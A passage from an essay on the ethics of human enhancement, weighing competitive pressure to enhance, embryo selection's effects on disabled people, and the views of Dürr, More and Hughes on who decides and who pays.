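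The example is harsher than real life would usually be, because greater ability also benefits other people. If ten surgeons become more skilful, their patients gain even though the surgeons' ranking stays the same. Schooling puts similar pressure on people, and few would abolish it. But a year of school has known effects, whereas someone who changes his brain to keep a job may not be able to reverse the change.

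In an article for the University of Fribourg, the theologian Oliver Dürr asks who decides what counts as an improvement. More's answer is that each person does. But parents who choose among embryos decide for someone else, and thousands of them can act on the same prejudice without anyone ordering them to. If most parents chose embryos without a certain disability, the people who still had it might find fewer schools, doctors and employers ready to accommodate them.

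Hughes's proposal that governments pay for enhancement would make access fairer. It would also increase the pressure on people who prefer to stay unenhanced, because they would have more enhanced rivals. Laws against discrimination could partly protect them, though an employer who hires whoever works fastest might not be breaking any.
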